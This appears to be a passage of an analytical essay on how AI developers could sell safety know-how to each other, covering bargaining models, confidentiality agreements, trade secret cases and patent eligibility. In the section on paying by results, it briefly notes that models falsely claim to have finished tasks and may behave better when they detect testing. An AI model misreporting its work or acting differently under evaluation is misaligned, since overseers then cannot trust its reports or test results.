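| 60 | 60 | 40 | C outbids B, and both have the method |

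In the first row, the threat to tell C has no force, even though B has the most to lose there. Competition would wipe out C's profit as well, so C has no reason to pay and the researcher gains nothing by telling it. Anton and Yao (2002) confirm this in *The Sale of Ideas*. They add that the threat gets weaker as the seller gets richer, because the buyer can then more easily design a contract that neutralises it.

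Developer A would have trouble using this threat because, unlike the model's inventor, it competes with the buyers. A already uses its method, so B could never have it to itself, and telling C would also hurt A. The model better fits an outside specialist, or an employee who has discovered something and not yet told anyone. Anton and Yao describe the employee's case as a direct application of the seller's problem, where the employer is the natural buyer but the employee could leave and develop the idea at a start-up instead.

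The threat also assumes that B suffers when C gets the method. That is plausible if customers choose between B and C according to how honestly their models report their work. But suppose the method prevents a kind of misuse that would cost B 100 in lawsuits and repairs, whether or not C has the same protection. B then gains nothing extra from being the only user, so it would pay nothing for the researcher's silence. If an accident at C would bring new restrictions on the whole industry, B would prefer the researcher to tell C. So the threat probably works better for techniques that make a product more attractive than for techniques that prevent disasters.

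Even where B would suffer, the parties need something measurable to base a contract on. Anton and Yao assume that everyone can observe the profits from an invention and that a contract can depend on them. B sells a whole model, so it would be hard to tell how much of its revenue came from more honest reports.

### Revealing part of the idea

A seller can also show part of an idea and charge for the rest. Anton and Yao's examples are an inventor who demonstrates a prototype at a trade show but doesn't let buyers take it apart, and one who leaves important implementation details out of a pitch to investors.

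Disclosure gives some proof of quality because nobody can reveal more than they know. But a seller could reveal everything it has and claim to be holding back more. In Anton and Yao's model, the seller therefore also puts up a bond, money it loses if the buyer does not succeed.

The model has two companies trying to develop the same product. A company earns a prize only if it succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the prize is 100 and each company has a 40% chance of success on its own. The seller's know-how would raise a company's chance to 80%. The seller reveals part of it to both companies, which may use that part freely. They then bid for the rest, and the seller gives it only to the higher bidder.

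The amount the seller has to reveal depends on the bond. Write *a* for each company's own chance of success, *q* for its chance with all the seller's know-how, *P* for the prize and *L* for the bond. In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, it reveals enough to raise both companies' chances to

*r* = *L*/*P* + (1 − *L*/(*aP*)) × *q*

and earns (*q* − *r*) × *P* on average, provided that *L* is less than *aP*. With a bond of 10, *r* is 70%, so the seller gives away three-quarters of the improvement and earns 10.

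| Bond | Both companies' chance of success after the free disclosure | Seller's average earnings | Share of the know-how's full value of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 70% | 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 60% | 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 50% | 30 | 75% |
| 40 (the limit) | 40% | 40 | 100% |

The bond works because it leaves a seller with nothing to gain by exaggerating its know-how. With a bond of 10, the seller receives about 73 if the winner alone succeeds and pays the winner 10 otherwise. The winner has an 80% chance of success and the other company a 30% chance of failure, so the winner succeeds alone 24% of the time, and the seller averages 10. A weaker seller, whose know-how would raise a company's chance only to 75%, could make the same disclosure and sign the same contract. But it would collect the 73 less often and average 8.75, the same as it would earn by making the smaller disclosure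 that matches its know-how.

An inventor who spends everything developing an idea therefore has little left to post as a bond. Anton and Yao suggest that such an inventor may do better to sell earlier, or to find a venture capitalist before approaching buyers. Besides cash, a bond can be a low salary combined with stock options, or a small firm included in the sale.

The seller can make the first disclosure to one company in private and still earn the same amount. If that company makes a poor offer, the seller can refuse it and disclose publicly, which brings the other company into the bidding.

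Competition accounts for most of the price in the example with a bond of 10. The undisclosed know-how directly improves the winner's prospects by only 3. The winner pays another 7 because the know-how would otherwise go to its competitor, making the competitor safer and reducing the winner's chance of succeeding alone.

Large AI developers can easily afford a bond, so money is unlikely to stop A. A bigger difficulty is choosing the event that decides who pays. A and B might use a test score, with A paying B if B's models still misreport their work too often after three months. But B's own engineers might fix the problem by then, and B would owe A for work those engineers did. B might also apply the method carelessly to avoid paying. A also has to find something to reveal that does not give away the rest. If A says that the order of the training stages matters, B may need only a few experiments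 to find a good order.

Some know-how has parts that are easier to copy than others. Anton and Yao give a biotechnology example in which the seller can patent a host cell but not the process for using it. They show that the seller earns more by selling the protected part first, then using the proceeds as a bond when selling the rest, than by selling both together. A small safety firm might similarly sell access to a classifier run on its own computers before offering the training recipe.

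### Selling in instalments

Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) studied a company deciding whether to hire someone who may not be competent for a project. The candidate can prove competence, but once the company has the proof, it might not pay for it. *Selling Information* shows that the candidate can do best by giving away some of the evidence and selling the rest a little at a time.

A dataset of safety know-how could be sold this way. Suppose A has 10,000 examples that train a model to admit when it has not finished a task. A gives B 1,000 of them for free, and B trains a small model on them and measures the improvement. B then buys further batches of 1,000, paying for each in advance. If a batch is useless, B loses one payment and stops buying. A keeps any examples B has not paid for. The free batch costs A some income, but B might otherwise have too little confidence to buy anything.

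Hörner and Skrzypacz found that the seller can capture only part of the information's value this way, though a third party can help it capture more. A would also have to watch how quickly the benefit of additional examples falls. If the first 3,000 examples produce most of the improvement, B has little reason to buy the other 7,000.

The method depends on information that comes in pieces. In an earlier version of the paper, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2010) call such information "divisible hard evidence", meaning that the seller can hand over as much proof as it likes and the buyer can check it. Much safety know-how is not like this. A cannot sell half of a negative result that fits in one sentence. A recipe has more parts, but the early steps may achieve nothing until B has the last one, so buying them would not give B any more confidence.

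A list of 200 failed experiments looks more promising, because A could give B 20 entries and sell the rest in groups. But B could check an entry only by rerunning the experiment, and B would be buying the list to avoid that expense. B might check a few entries at random and trust A about the others, but then the sale would depend on A's honesty as well as on instalments.

### Trusting the seller

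Leppälä argues that buyers can often value information before they see it, since otherwise no one could ask a question without already knowing the answer. A buyer who can value a method in advance is then unsure only whether the seller has it and will hand over the real one.

Leppälä uses these doubts to explain how a seller could keep its market without a legal ban on resale. He imagines a research company that sells information to several competing manufacturers but does not compete with them. After receiving payment, the research company loses nothing by telling the truth. A manufacturer that resold the information would strengthen a competitor, so it would do better to take the money and pass on something false. The other manufacturers expect this and buy only from the research company.

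With the earlier numbers, this seller can earn more than the researcher who threatens to tell a competitor. The seller cannot credibly promise to sell to only one developer, so B and C each base their price on the 30 they would earn if both used the method. If they think there is a 90% chance that the seller has the method, each will pay up to 27. The seller can then earn up to 54, compared with about 30 for the researcher, and both developers get the method.

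The same reasoning suggests that developers would find it hard to trade know-how with each other. If developer A sells a recipe to its competitor B, A would gain by changing one important setting after B has paid. Leppälä assumes that a buyer cannot prove in court whether bad information came from dishonesty or from an honest mistake. B would have the same difficulty, because a method can fail on another company's models for many innocent reasons. If B expects A to cheat, it will offer almost nothing, however good A's research is. Outside specialists would therefore have an advantage over a competing developer, even one that knows more.

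A has less reason to cheat when making a competitor safer doesn't hurt A. If A's method prevents a disaster that would damage the whole industry, A wants B to apply it correctly. B can then trust A, but nobody could charge B much for keeping the method from C. The two replies to Arrow therefore suit different kinds of safety know-how.

A false method can also cost B more than the purchase price. In the earlier example, B would pay up to $5.4 million for a 54% chance of getting the right method. If a false method would waste $5 million of training, B should subtract 46% of that amount, or $2.3 million, and pay no more than $3.1 million. Leppälä leaves this loss out of his main examples but says the buyer's price should reflect it.

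His result also relies on sellers telling the truth when they would gain nothing by lying. He defends this as a reasonable default, but concedes that there would be no trade if sellers in that position never told the truth.

### Dealing with the same companies again

Reputation, which Leppälä leaves to later research, could give a buyer a reason to pay after seeing the idea. Suppose A shows B a new method every year, each worth $10 million to B, and asks for payment afterwards. B can take one method without paying, but A will then never show B another. If a deal next year matters 90% as much to B as a deal today, B does better by paying any price up to $9 million. If it matters only half as much, perhaps because B doubts that A will have anything new, the limit falls to $5 million.

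Leading AI developers are in some ways well placed for this. There are only a few of them, they already meet through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and their employees know one another. If B took a method from A without paying, C would probably hear about it and be more careful with B. A newcomer that sells one idea and then leaves the field has no such protection.

But A must be able to tell whether B has cheated. After seeing the method, B could say that it did not work on its models, or that its own engineers had already thought of it. A might be able to test B's released models for signs of the method, but if A had told B about a failed experiment, the models would show no sign of it. Reputation also works less well when companies expect one of them to pull far ahead, because the leader would then have less to lose from ending the exchange.

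*Intellectual property disclosure as threat*, by Baker, Lee and Mezzetti, combines reputation with the threat to tell others. It models leading companies that decide whether to share knowledge and then whether to enter each other's markets. When the companies care enough about future profits, being able to license knowledge to outsiders gives them another way to punish a company that breaks its word. When they are impatient, the same option makes cooperation harder.

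*Intellectual Property Disclosure as “Threat”*, a closely related paper, argues that disclosure can be a stronger punishment than entering the cheating company's market directly. The punishing company may fail to develop a competing product, but it can make sure that somebody else does by sharing what it knows. A could punish B this way by publishing methods that B hoped to keep between the two of them. Publishing safety techniques would benefit the public, but A would lose its own advantage too, and B might doubt that A would go through with it.

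### How sellers behave in practice

Sellers do reveal ideas without much protection. *Attracting Skeptical Buyers* (Anton and Yao, 2008) reports that sellers often waive their confidentiality rights, and explains this as a way to win over doubtful buyers. Film scripts are a useful test because Leppälä names screenplays among the few products that may be hard to describe without giving away the central idea. Yet Hollywood writers regularly sell stories before writing them. In a pitch, a writer describes the story to a producer or studio, hoping to be paid to write the script. The writer can instead finish the script before looking for a buyer.

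Luo (2014), in *When to Sell Your Idea*, modelled the choice between selling an idea early and developing it first, and tested the model on sales of original film ideas. Buyers were reluctant to meet unproven writers who had only an early idea, so these writers had to finish the script or give up. Experienced writers could sell at either stage, and tended to sell their weaker ideas as pitches and develop their better ones into scripts.

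Part of the obstacle, then, was getting a hearing. A studio may not think an unknown writer's pitch is worth an hour, even if the writer is willing to reveal everything. A little-known researcher offering an AI developer a half-tested safety idea may have the same problem, and may have to run expensive experiments before anyone listens. An established developer would have no trouble getting a meeting. But the comparison has limits, because copyright protects the text of a finished script, and a writer does not compete with the studio for film audiences.

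Start-ups that look for corporate investors are closer to AI developers in this respect. A large company that invests in a start-up may also be able to copy its invention, and usually wants to see the invention before investing. Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to Interorganizational Knowledge Acquisition*, examined about 1,600 start-ups to see whether being in the same industry as a corporation made a start-up more or less likely to receive its money, and whether this depended on how well the law protected inventions in that industry.

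Where protection was weak, corporations were less likely to invest in start-ups in their own industry than in other start-ups, but where it was strong, they were more likely to. One would expect this pattern if start-ups were afraid to show their inventions to companies that could copy them. It doesn't prove that fear was the cause, since industries with weak protection differ from others in many ways, and we can't tell which side turned down an investment that never happened. But if threats, partial disclosure and reputation usually gave sellers enough protection, weak legal rights should have made less difference. The corporations that could make the best use of a start-up's invention were often in its own industry, just as the developers that could make the best use of A's method are A's competitors.

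## Why do confidentiality agreements and licences fall short?

A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to use it or pass it on. A licence is permission to use it on agreed terms, usually for a fee. Companies in many industries use the two together to get around Arrow's problem when they sell know-how. Suppose developer A has a method for making models report their work honestly. Developer B could promise to keep the method secret, inspect it, and then either buy a licence or go without using it. But these promises protect A only if it can find out when B has broken them, which is difficult with a training method. Other difficulties begin earlier, when A first offers B the method.

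### The first talk and the signature

In the first call, A can say what its method achieves without giving much away. B then asks how it works. If A answers before B has signed anything, B probably owes A no duty of secrecy. A may also lose its legal protection, because the law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. So A asks B to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

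B may refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement. Its own researchers are working on the same fault and may already be experimenting with the order of the training stages. If B signs, learns that the order matters and later releases a model trained in a new order, A may accuse it of using the secret. B would then have to show where its idea came from, which could mean showing its research records to a competitor's lawyers. Venture capitalists often refuse to sign for a similar reason, since they hear many overlapping pitches.

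Suppose, as in the earlier example, that B would pay up to $5.4 million for the method. Suppose also that signing creates a one-in-twenty chance of a lawsuit that delays a model at a cost of $200 million. Signing then costs B $10 million on average, so B would do better not to look. A company with no research team would face less legal risk, but it would be less able to use a training method.

Lawyers have partial remedies. B could send people who do not work on training, but they would be poor judges of the method, and B would have to keep them away from related research afterwards. B could also leave a dated record of its own work with a lawyer before the meeting, but this would help only with ideas its researchers had already written down. Or B could ask for a residuals clause, which lets its staff use whatever they remember without notes. That would suit B, but everyone at the meeting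 would remember that the order of the stages matters, so A would give away its main finding.

The agreement must also say what it covers. If it covers everything about training models to be honest, B will reject it because it would also cover B's own research. If it mentions the order of the training stages, B learns where to look before signing.

### What trade secret law protects

If B does sign and then breaks its promise, A can sue for breach of contract. A may also be able to sue under trade secret law. In the United States, owners of trade secrets can sue in federal court under the *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016*, and states have their own trade secret laws.

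The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) treats all kinds of scientific, technical and business information as trade secrets, including unwritten methods and techniques, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A's method would probably qualify unless A had published it. A list of failed experiments might also qualify, since it would save a competitor money.

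Misappropriation, the legal term for wrongfully taking or using a secret, can happen in two main ways. One is acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means such as theft, bribery, deception, spying or persuading somebody to break a duty of secrecy. The other is using or disclosing a secret without consent, despite knowing that it came with a duty to protect it or limit its use. B would misappropriate A's method in the second way if it signed the agreement and then trained a model with the method without paying.

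The statute's definition of improper means excludes independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is working out how something was made by studying it. Trade secret law protects against theft and broken confidences, and someone who finds an idea alone has neither stolen it nor broken a confidence. A patent owner can stop an independent inventor from using the invention, but has to publish it, and the patent eventually expires. If trade secret law gave the same power without these conditions, A could forever forbid B to use something that B had discovered itself and had no way of knowing belonged to A.

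B can therefore wait for its own researchers to find the method, or query A's released model to try to infer how A trained it. A's terms of service may forbid some of these queries, which would give A a contract claim. But if B finds the same method lawfully after talks with A fail, A may find it hard to believe that B did so without help, and B would find it just as hard to prove.

A court can order B to stop using the method. It can also make B pay for A's losses and any further gains B made, or pay a reasonable royalty instead. If B acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award extra damages of up to twice that amount. A has three years to sue from when it discovered the misuse, or should have with reasonable care.

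How far this deters B depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose B would gain $10 million by using the method without paying, and A could win $10 million in damages. B would profit on average unless it was certain to lose in court. If the court added the maximum penalty, B would owe $30 million, which would deter it if the chance of losing was above one in three. An order to withdraw a model could cost B much more, but A would still have to persuade a court that B had used the method.

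The Act also protects individuals who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This matters for safety know-how because a developer's records of what failed may show that the developer broke a rule.

### When engineers change employers

Next, B's engineers spend two days at A inspecting the method. They read training logs, question the people who built it, and learn which of A's engineers understands it best. Six months later, B offers that engineer a job. A could have asked B to promise not to recruit the people it met, but such promises between employers can break competition law.

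In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, A also cannot prevent this by having employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes these non-compete clauses void. Since January 2024, employees have also been able to sue over them, even if they signed in another state, and the new rules required employers to tell staff that existing clauses were void.

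Federal law respects this rule. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge cannot stop someone from taking a job, and can put conditions on the job only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what the person knows. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, for federal courts in California and other western states, says that facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets but skills and talents developed at work are not. The exact data mixture in A's recipe could therefore be a secret even if the engineer carries it only in memory. A sense of when a training run is about to go wrong would more likely count as skill, which the engineer can take to B.

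xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to win a case over departing staff. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". It had pointed instead to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

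By the end, according to Mondaq, xAI's theory had narrowed to the allegation that Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, had revealed training techniques for the model Grok 4 during a presentation to OpenAI, which was recruiting him. The techniques concerned reinforcement learning and other post-training, which follows a model's initial training. Developers also do much of their safety training during post-training, so the alleged secrets resemble what A wants to sell.

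Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend it. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that Li was disclosing trade secrets. Li had allegedly shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers could have thought the word referred to the recruitment process. Lin also held that a company must actively acquire a secret, not just receive it. xAI had complained that OpenAI asked a new hire about past work, but Lin regarded such questions as a routine part of hiring, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

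xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July. Hours later, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. The court refused on 30 September because xAI's claims, although they had failed, were not "objectively specious", as Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

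A would start from a better position than xAI, because B, having promised to protect the method, could hardly claim not to know it was secret. But B would have received the method lawfully, so A would need evidence that B had used it or passed it on.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July, shows what evidence of misused confidential information can look like. Apple alleges that a former engineer downloaded dozens of its confidential files while working for OpenAI, and that OpenAI's hardware chief asked job candidates to bring actual parts to interviews. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Freedom Bunker's *Judge “Highly Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. An injunction would not be a final judgment on whether OpenAI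 stole anything. Downloads and missing parts leave a trail, but an engineer can remember the order of two training stages without creating any record.

### Paying by results

If the inspection goes well, A and B have to agree on a price. Maurseth and Svensson (2020) point out in *The Importance of Tacit Knowledge* that a fixed fee puts all the risk on the buyer, while a royalty shares it between buyer and seller. A royalty on one part of a model would be hard to calculate, so the obvious alternative is for B to pay only if the method works.

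Testing a method's effect is feasible for common failures. Suppose B's models falsely claim to have finished 10% of their tasks, and A promises that its method will halve that rate. B could train one version of a model with the method and one without, then give each about 430 tasks. If A is right, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

But buyers may care most about failures that are rare and very damaging. Suppose A also has a method that stops AI agents from deleting customers' files, and A promises a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If no failures are seen, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. This is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural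 logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With no failures in 300 trials, B can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, B needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 if there is one failure. A trial in which an agent works through a long task might cost $20. At that price, 300,000 trials would cost $6 million, more than the $5.4 million B was willing to pay for A's other method.

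The test is also risky for A. Suppose B pays only if all 300,000 trials are clean.

| True failure rate with A's method | Chance that A is paid |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 97% |

If A's method only just delivered what A promised, A would go unpaid 19 times out of 20. Even if the method were ten times better, A would go unpaid about a quarter of the time. The contract could allow a few failures, but B would then need more trials to be equally confident.

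Clean trials also don't show how the method performs under conditions that B did not test. A method that never fails on English programming tasks may fail when the instructions are in Korean, or when an attacker has studied it. Running 1,000 prompts 300 times each produces 300,000 trials, but they mostly give information about those 1,000 prompts. If the program that checks the results detects only half the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. A model may also behave better when it can detect that it is being tested.

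The results also depend on B's model and effort. Suppose the rate of false claims falls only from 10% to 8%. A might say that B used too few training examples, and B might reply that the method does not suit its models. An outsider would struggle to tell who was right, even with complete records.

Sharing the gains does not fully solve this. In Maurseth and Svensson's model, both sides do too little when each receives only part of the profit. If A gets 40% of the gain, it will stop helping once another day of its engineers' time costs more than 40% of what that day adds. B also has a reason to hold back, because it pays the full cost of its own work but keeps only 60% of what that work adds.

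### Getting the seller to teach

Suppose A and B agree on a price anyway. A has to transfer the method, including the tacit knowledge missing from its documents. If B has already paid in full, A has little reason to send its best engineers. If payment is due afterwards, B can learn what it needs and then refuse to pay.

*Licensing Tacit Knowledge* (Arora, 1995) showed that a simple contract can solve this problem if the know-how comes with something the seller can protect. In the paper's model, that was a patent, which the know-how made more valuable. B pays an entry fee, and A then teaches B. B receives the legal right to use the invention only if it then pays a second fee.

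Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method would earn B 100 if A teaches it well and B has the right to use it. Without that right, B would earn only 30 from what it has learned, because it would have to work around the patent or risk a lawsuit. Teaching the method well costs A 20, and the contract sets the second fee at 70.

If A teaches well, the right adds 70 to B's profit, which is just enough to make the fee worth paying. If A teaches badly, the method might earn 60 with the right and 18 without it. The right would then add only 42, so B would refuse to pay the fee. A therefore has a reason to teach well and B has a reason to pay, without a court having to measure how much A taught.

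With an entry fee, A can charge for the 30 that B could earn without the right. If B has to spend 10 to use the method, A can charge up to 20 at the start. A then receives 90 in total, and B is no worse off than without the deal.

The arrangement fails if the protection is too weak. If B could still earn a share *s* of the profit without the protected part, the second fee cannot be more than (1 − *s*) times the full profit, and it must at least cover the cost of teaching. In this example *s* is 30%, and the contract would still work at 80%. At 90%, the right would add only 10, so A would not spend 20 on teaching the method well.

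B must also be unable to renegotiate the price. Once A has taught the method, B could refuse to pay 70 and offer less. Maurseth and Svensson show that two sides with equal bargaining power would settle on half the value of the right, or 35. A would expect this and teach less, since it would gain only 35 cents from each extra dollar of profit that its teaching created.

Arora's contract does not solve the valuation problem. Maurseth and Svensson's version assumes that both sides know what the method can do when they sign. But in practice, B has to believe in the method before it pays the entry fee. The weaker the protection, the more of the price A has to collect through that fee.

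There is some evidence that teaching matters. Using a survey of the inventors behind 867 Swedish patents granted in 1998 to individuals and to firms with up to 1,000 employees, Maurseth and Svensson found that inventors' involvement correlated strongly and positively with profit when another company bought or licensed the patent. But inventors sold or licensed only 65 of the patents at first, and they may have been more willing to help with projects that already looked promising.

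In a later paper, *Contracting for tacit knowledge*, Arora used data on technology contracts with Indian firms to test bundling. The results suggested that selling know-how together with other inputs may make the transfer more efficient. India is a useful comparison for AI developers because it had weak patent protection at the time.

### Keeping control after the sale

Once B has the method, A can rarely see what B does with it. The licence might cover one model for one year, but B's engineers will still know the method when they train the next model. B could also train the next model on the licensed model's answers, which would transfer some of the benefit without using A's method again.

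The evidence would be in B's training records. A could ask a court to make B hand them over, but it would first need a plausible case. After its first complaint failed, xAI asked Judge Lin for six months to look for evidence. She refused because xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

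Disclosure laws may help a little. *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (Weld, 2026) reports that California requires AI companies to disclose what they include in training their models, and that xAI has asked the courts to block the law. But a description of the data B used would not necessarily reveal the order of its training stages. If A were selling a dataset, it could include a few strange examples and check whether B's later models had learned them, but B could defeat this by rewording or filtering the data. A contract could also let A inspect B's training runs, but B would hardly want to give a competitor that access, and a neutral inspector would need much the same access.

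A would not have to watch B so closely if the method depended on an input that A kept supplying. That input could replace the patent in Arora's contract if the know-how were worth much more with it than without it, and if A could withhold it.

For example, A could run a classifier on its own computers, teach B how to adapt its model to the classifier's warnings, and then charge B for each month of access. If B stopped paying, A could switch the classifier off without proving anything in court. But B would be sending its customers' conversations to a competitor, and the classifier would delay every answer. B could also record the classifier's decisions and use them to train its own version, which would raise *s* month by month.

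Withdrawing a safety measure could also harm people outside the deal. If A switched off a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons, the public would be less safe, so A might be reluctant to do it. B could exploit that reluctance to demand a lower price.

Continued updates avoid some of these problems because B can run the classifier itself. They work best against attackers who adapt, such as people who keep inventing new jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier without updates would provide only 40% of the value of an updated one over the next year. B would then pay up to 60% of the updated classifier's value for the updates, much as companies pay for new virus definitions. If attackers stopped changing their methods, B would have little reason to renew.

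A could also keep a set of test questions private and charge B for scoring B's models on them. The scores would stay useful for longer than scores from a published test, but B could still use A's training method without buying them, and it might prefer to write its own tests.

A larger partnership can provide the protected input too. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's methods are part of a relationship that also gives it access to OpenAI's models. Two developers without such a relationship would have to create one, which is a lot to arrange for one technique.

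None of these inputs suits A's method for honest reporting very well. Once B knows which order to use and which examples to add, it can train every later model without A's help, so *s* is close to 100%. A could offer its engineers' time, but B would need less of it with each new model.

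## How far can patents protect a safety method?

A patent would let developer A explain its training method to developer B and still stop B from using it without paying. In principle, this is the kind of property right that Arrow said would remove the paradox.

In return, A has to publish the method. A patent describes how the invention works and lists numbered claims, which define what others may not do without permission. The protection usually lasts 20 years from filing.

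A could also patent the method and refuse to license it to anyone. If the method prevented serious harm, other developers' models would stay more dangerous than they needed to be, unless a government bought the patent and let everyone use it.

### Licensing before and after a patent

Some of the best evidence that patents help people sell ideas comes from *The Impact of Uncertain Intellectual Property Rights on the Market For Ideas* (Gans, Hsu and Stern, 2007), which examined 198 technologies that start-ups had patented and licensed to other companies. The licences dated from 1990 to 1999 and covered biotechnology, electronics, software and scientific instruments.

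The study compared licensing before and after the notice of allowance, a letter in which the patent office tells an applicant which claims it will grant. In a perfect market, this letter would not affect when companies signed a licence, because they could sign at once and agree a lower price to reflect the risk of a weak patent.

The paper's model shows why a seller might wait anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's method is worth 100 to B. There is a 50% chance that A's patent will be broad enough to stop B, and otherwise B can use the method for free. Waiting for the letter reduces the value of any deal by 20%. If A and B split the gains equally, A can charge 100 × ½ × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or 30, today. If A waits, it can charge 50 with a broad patent and nothing with a narrow one. That averages 25, or 20 after the loss from delay, so A should sign now.

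But suppose A's engineers could raise the value to 300 by teaching B the practical knowledge that the patent leaves out, which would cost A 65.

| What A does | A's average earnings |
|---|---|
| Signs now without teaching | 30 |
| Signs now and teaches | 25 |
| Waits, then teaches and signs only if the patent is broad | 34 |

A now does better by waiting, because it won't spend 65 on teaching until it knows that B cannot take the method for free. Sellers may also wait because buyers doubt their claims about the coming patent, or because searching for a buyer is expensive.

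Start-ups tended to wait for allowance before licensing. Allowance took more than 32 months on average, and 73% of the licences came after it. Gans and colleagues adjusted for industry, year of application and the length of the patent process, and estimated that an unlicensed technology was just under 70% more likely to find its first licensee in a given month after allowance than before it. If 2% of unlicensed technologies would otherwise find a licensee each month, a 70% increase would raise that to 3.4%, and the share licensed within a year would rise from about 22% to 34%.

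The timing suggests that the letter itself increased licensing. Licensing rose only slightly in the eight months before allowance, too little to distinguish from chance. It more than doubled in the eight months afterwards, then settled at about 25% above its starting level.

Every technology in the sample eventually received both a patent and a licence, so the study cannot show how many ideas went unsold for lack of a patent. Gans and colleagues think their estimate is probably an upper bound for start-ups in general.

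The effect was also weakest in the settings most like AI development. It was negligible in software, perhaps because products changed quickly, copyright offered another form of protection and many software patents were of doubtful quality. It was smaller in Silicon Valley too, where reputation and brokers may have partly substituted for patents. A would also be licensing to a direct competitor, whereas many start-ups license to larger companies that can bring their products to market.

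### A claim on training refusals

Suppose A has a new method for training refusals, meaning a model's habit of declining dangerous requests. In plain words, A might claim a method of:

1. collecting dangerous requests, along with harmless requests that use similar words;
2. having a model write several answers to each request;
3. using a second model to score the answers, with high marks for refusing dangerous requests and for helping with harmless ones;
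4. adjusting the first model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often; and
5. measuring which of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) matter most for refusals, and limiting how much later training can change them.

Steps 1 to 4 describe a fairly ordinary way to train refusals. Step 5 is A's main contribution. Developers often train a model further after its safety training, for example to make it better at programming, and this can weaken its refusals. A's method is meant to preserve them.

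### Which training methods are eligible

American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, however new or useful they are. Courts apply a two-step test from the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*. They first decide whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea or something else ineligible for a patent. If it is, they check whether the parts of the claim, separately or together, add an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into an eligible application. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, first applied this test to machine learning patents in that case.

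Recentive Analytics had patents on using machine learning to schedule events and create network maps for television broadcasters. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit held them ineligible because they claimed only "the application of generic machine learning to new data environments", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025). The court did not rule out patents that disclose improvements to the models themselves. Recentive complained that the court had confused eligibility with whether an invention is new, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

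A claim with only steps 1 to 4 would be vulnerable to challenge under *Recentive*. B could argue that A had applied a standard training process to dangerous requests. A could reply that it had improved the model itself, since a model that refuses the right requests is a better model. But a court might see this as a change in the model's outputs rather than in how it learns. Deciding which requests to refuse also looks more like setting a policy than solving an engineering problem.

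Carefully chosen training data would probably not make the claim patentable either. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled against Dental Monitoring, whose patents covered using machine learning to analyse pictures of teeth. Some of its claims required training on more than 1,000 labelled images, which the court treated as an ordinary part of machine learning, according to Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning*. The ruling does not bind later panels, but it suggests that a special collection of dangerous requests would not be enough.

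A has a better argument at step 5 because of *Ex parte Desjardins*, a September 2025 decision by an appeals panel at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Google DeepMind's application claimed a way to teach a model a new task "while protecting performance" on an earlier one, as quoted in Mondaq's *The Patent Office Just Opened The Door For AI Founders*. An earlier panel had rejected the claim as abstract. Fish & Richardson's *USPTO Adds Desjardins to MPEP Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance* says the appeals panel criticised that panel for judging the claim at too high a level of generality. The claimed adjustments to the model's parameters improved how the model worked. A could describe refusing dangerous requests as the earlier task and programming as the new one.

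The appeals panel's decision does not bind courts, and it left in place a separate rejection of DeepMind's claims as obvious, according to Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026). But USPTO (2025) announced on 5 December that it was adding *Desjardins* to its manual for examiners. Mondaq's *USPTO Patent Eligibility Guidance* explains that, under the new guidance, a claim must include the components or steps that produce the improvement. A therefore has to put step 5 in the claim itself, not just describe it elsewhere in the patent.

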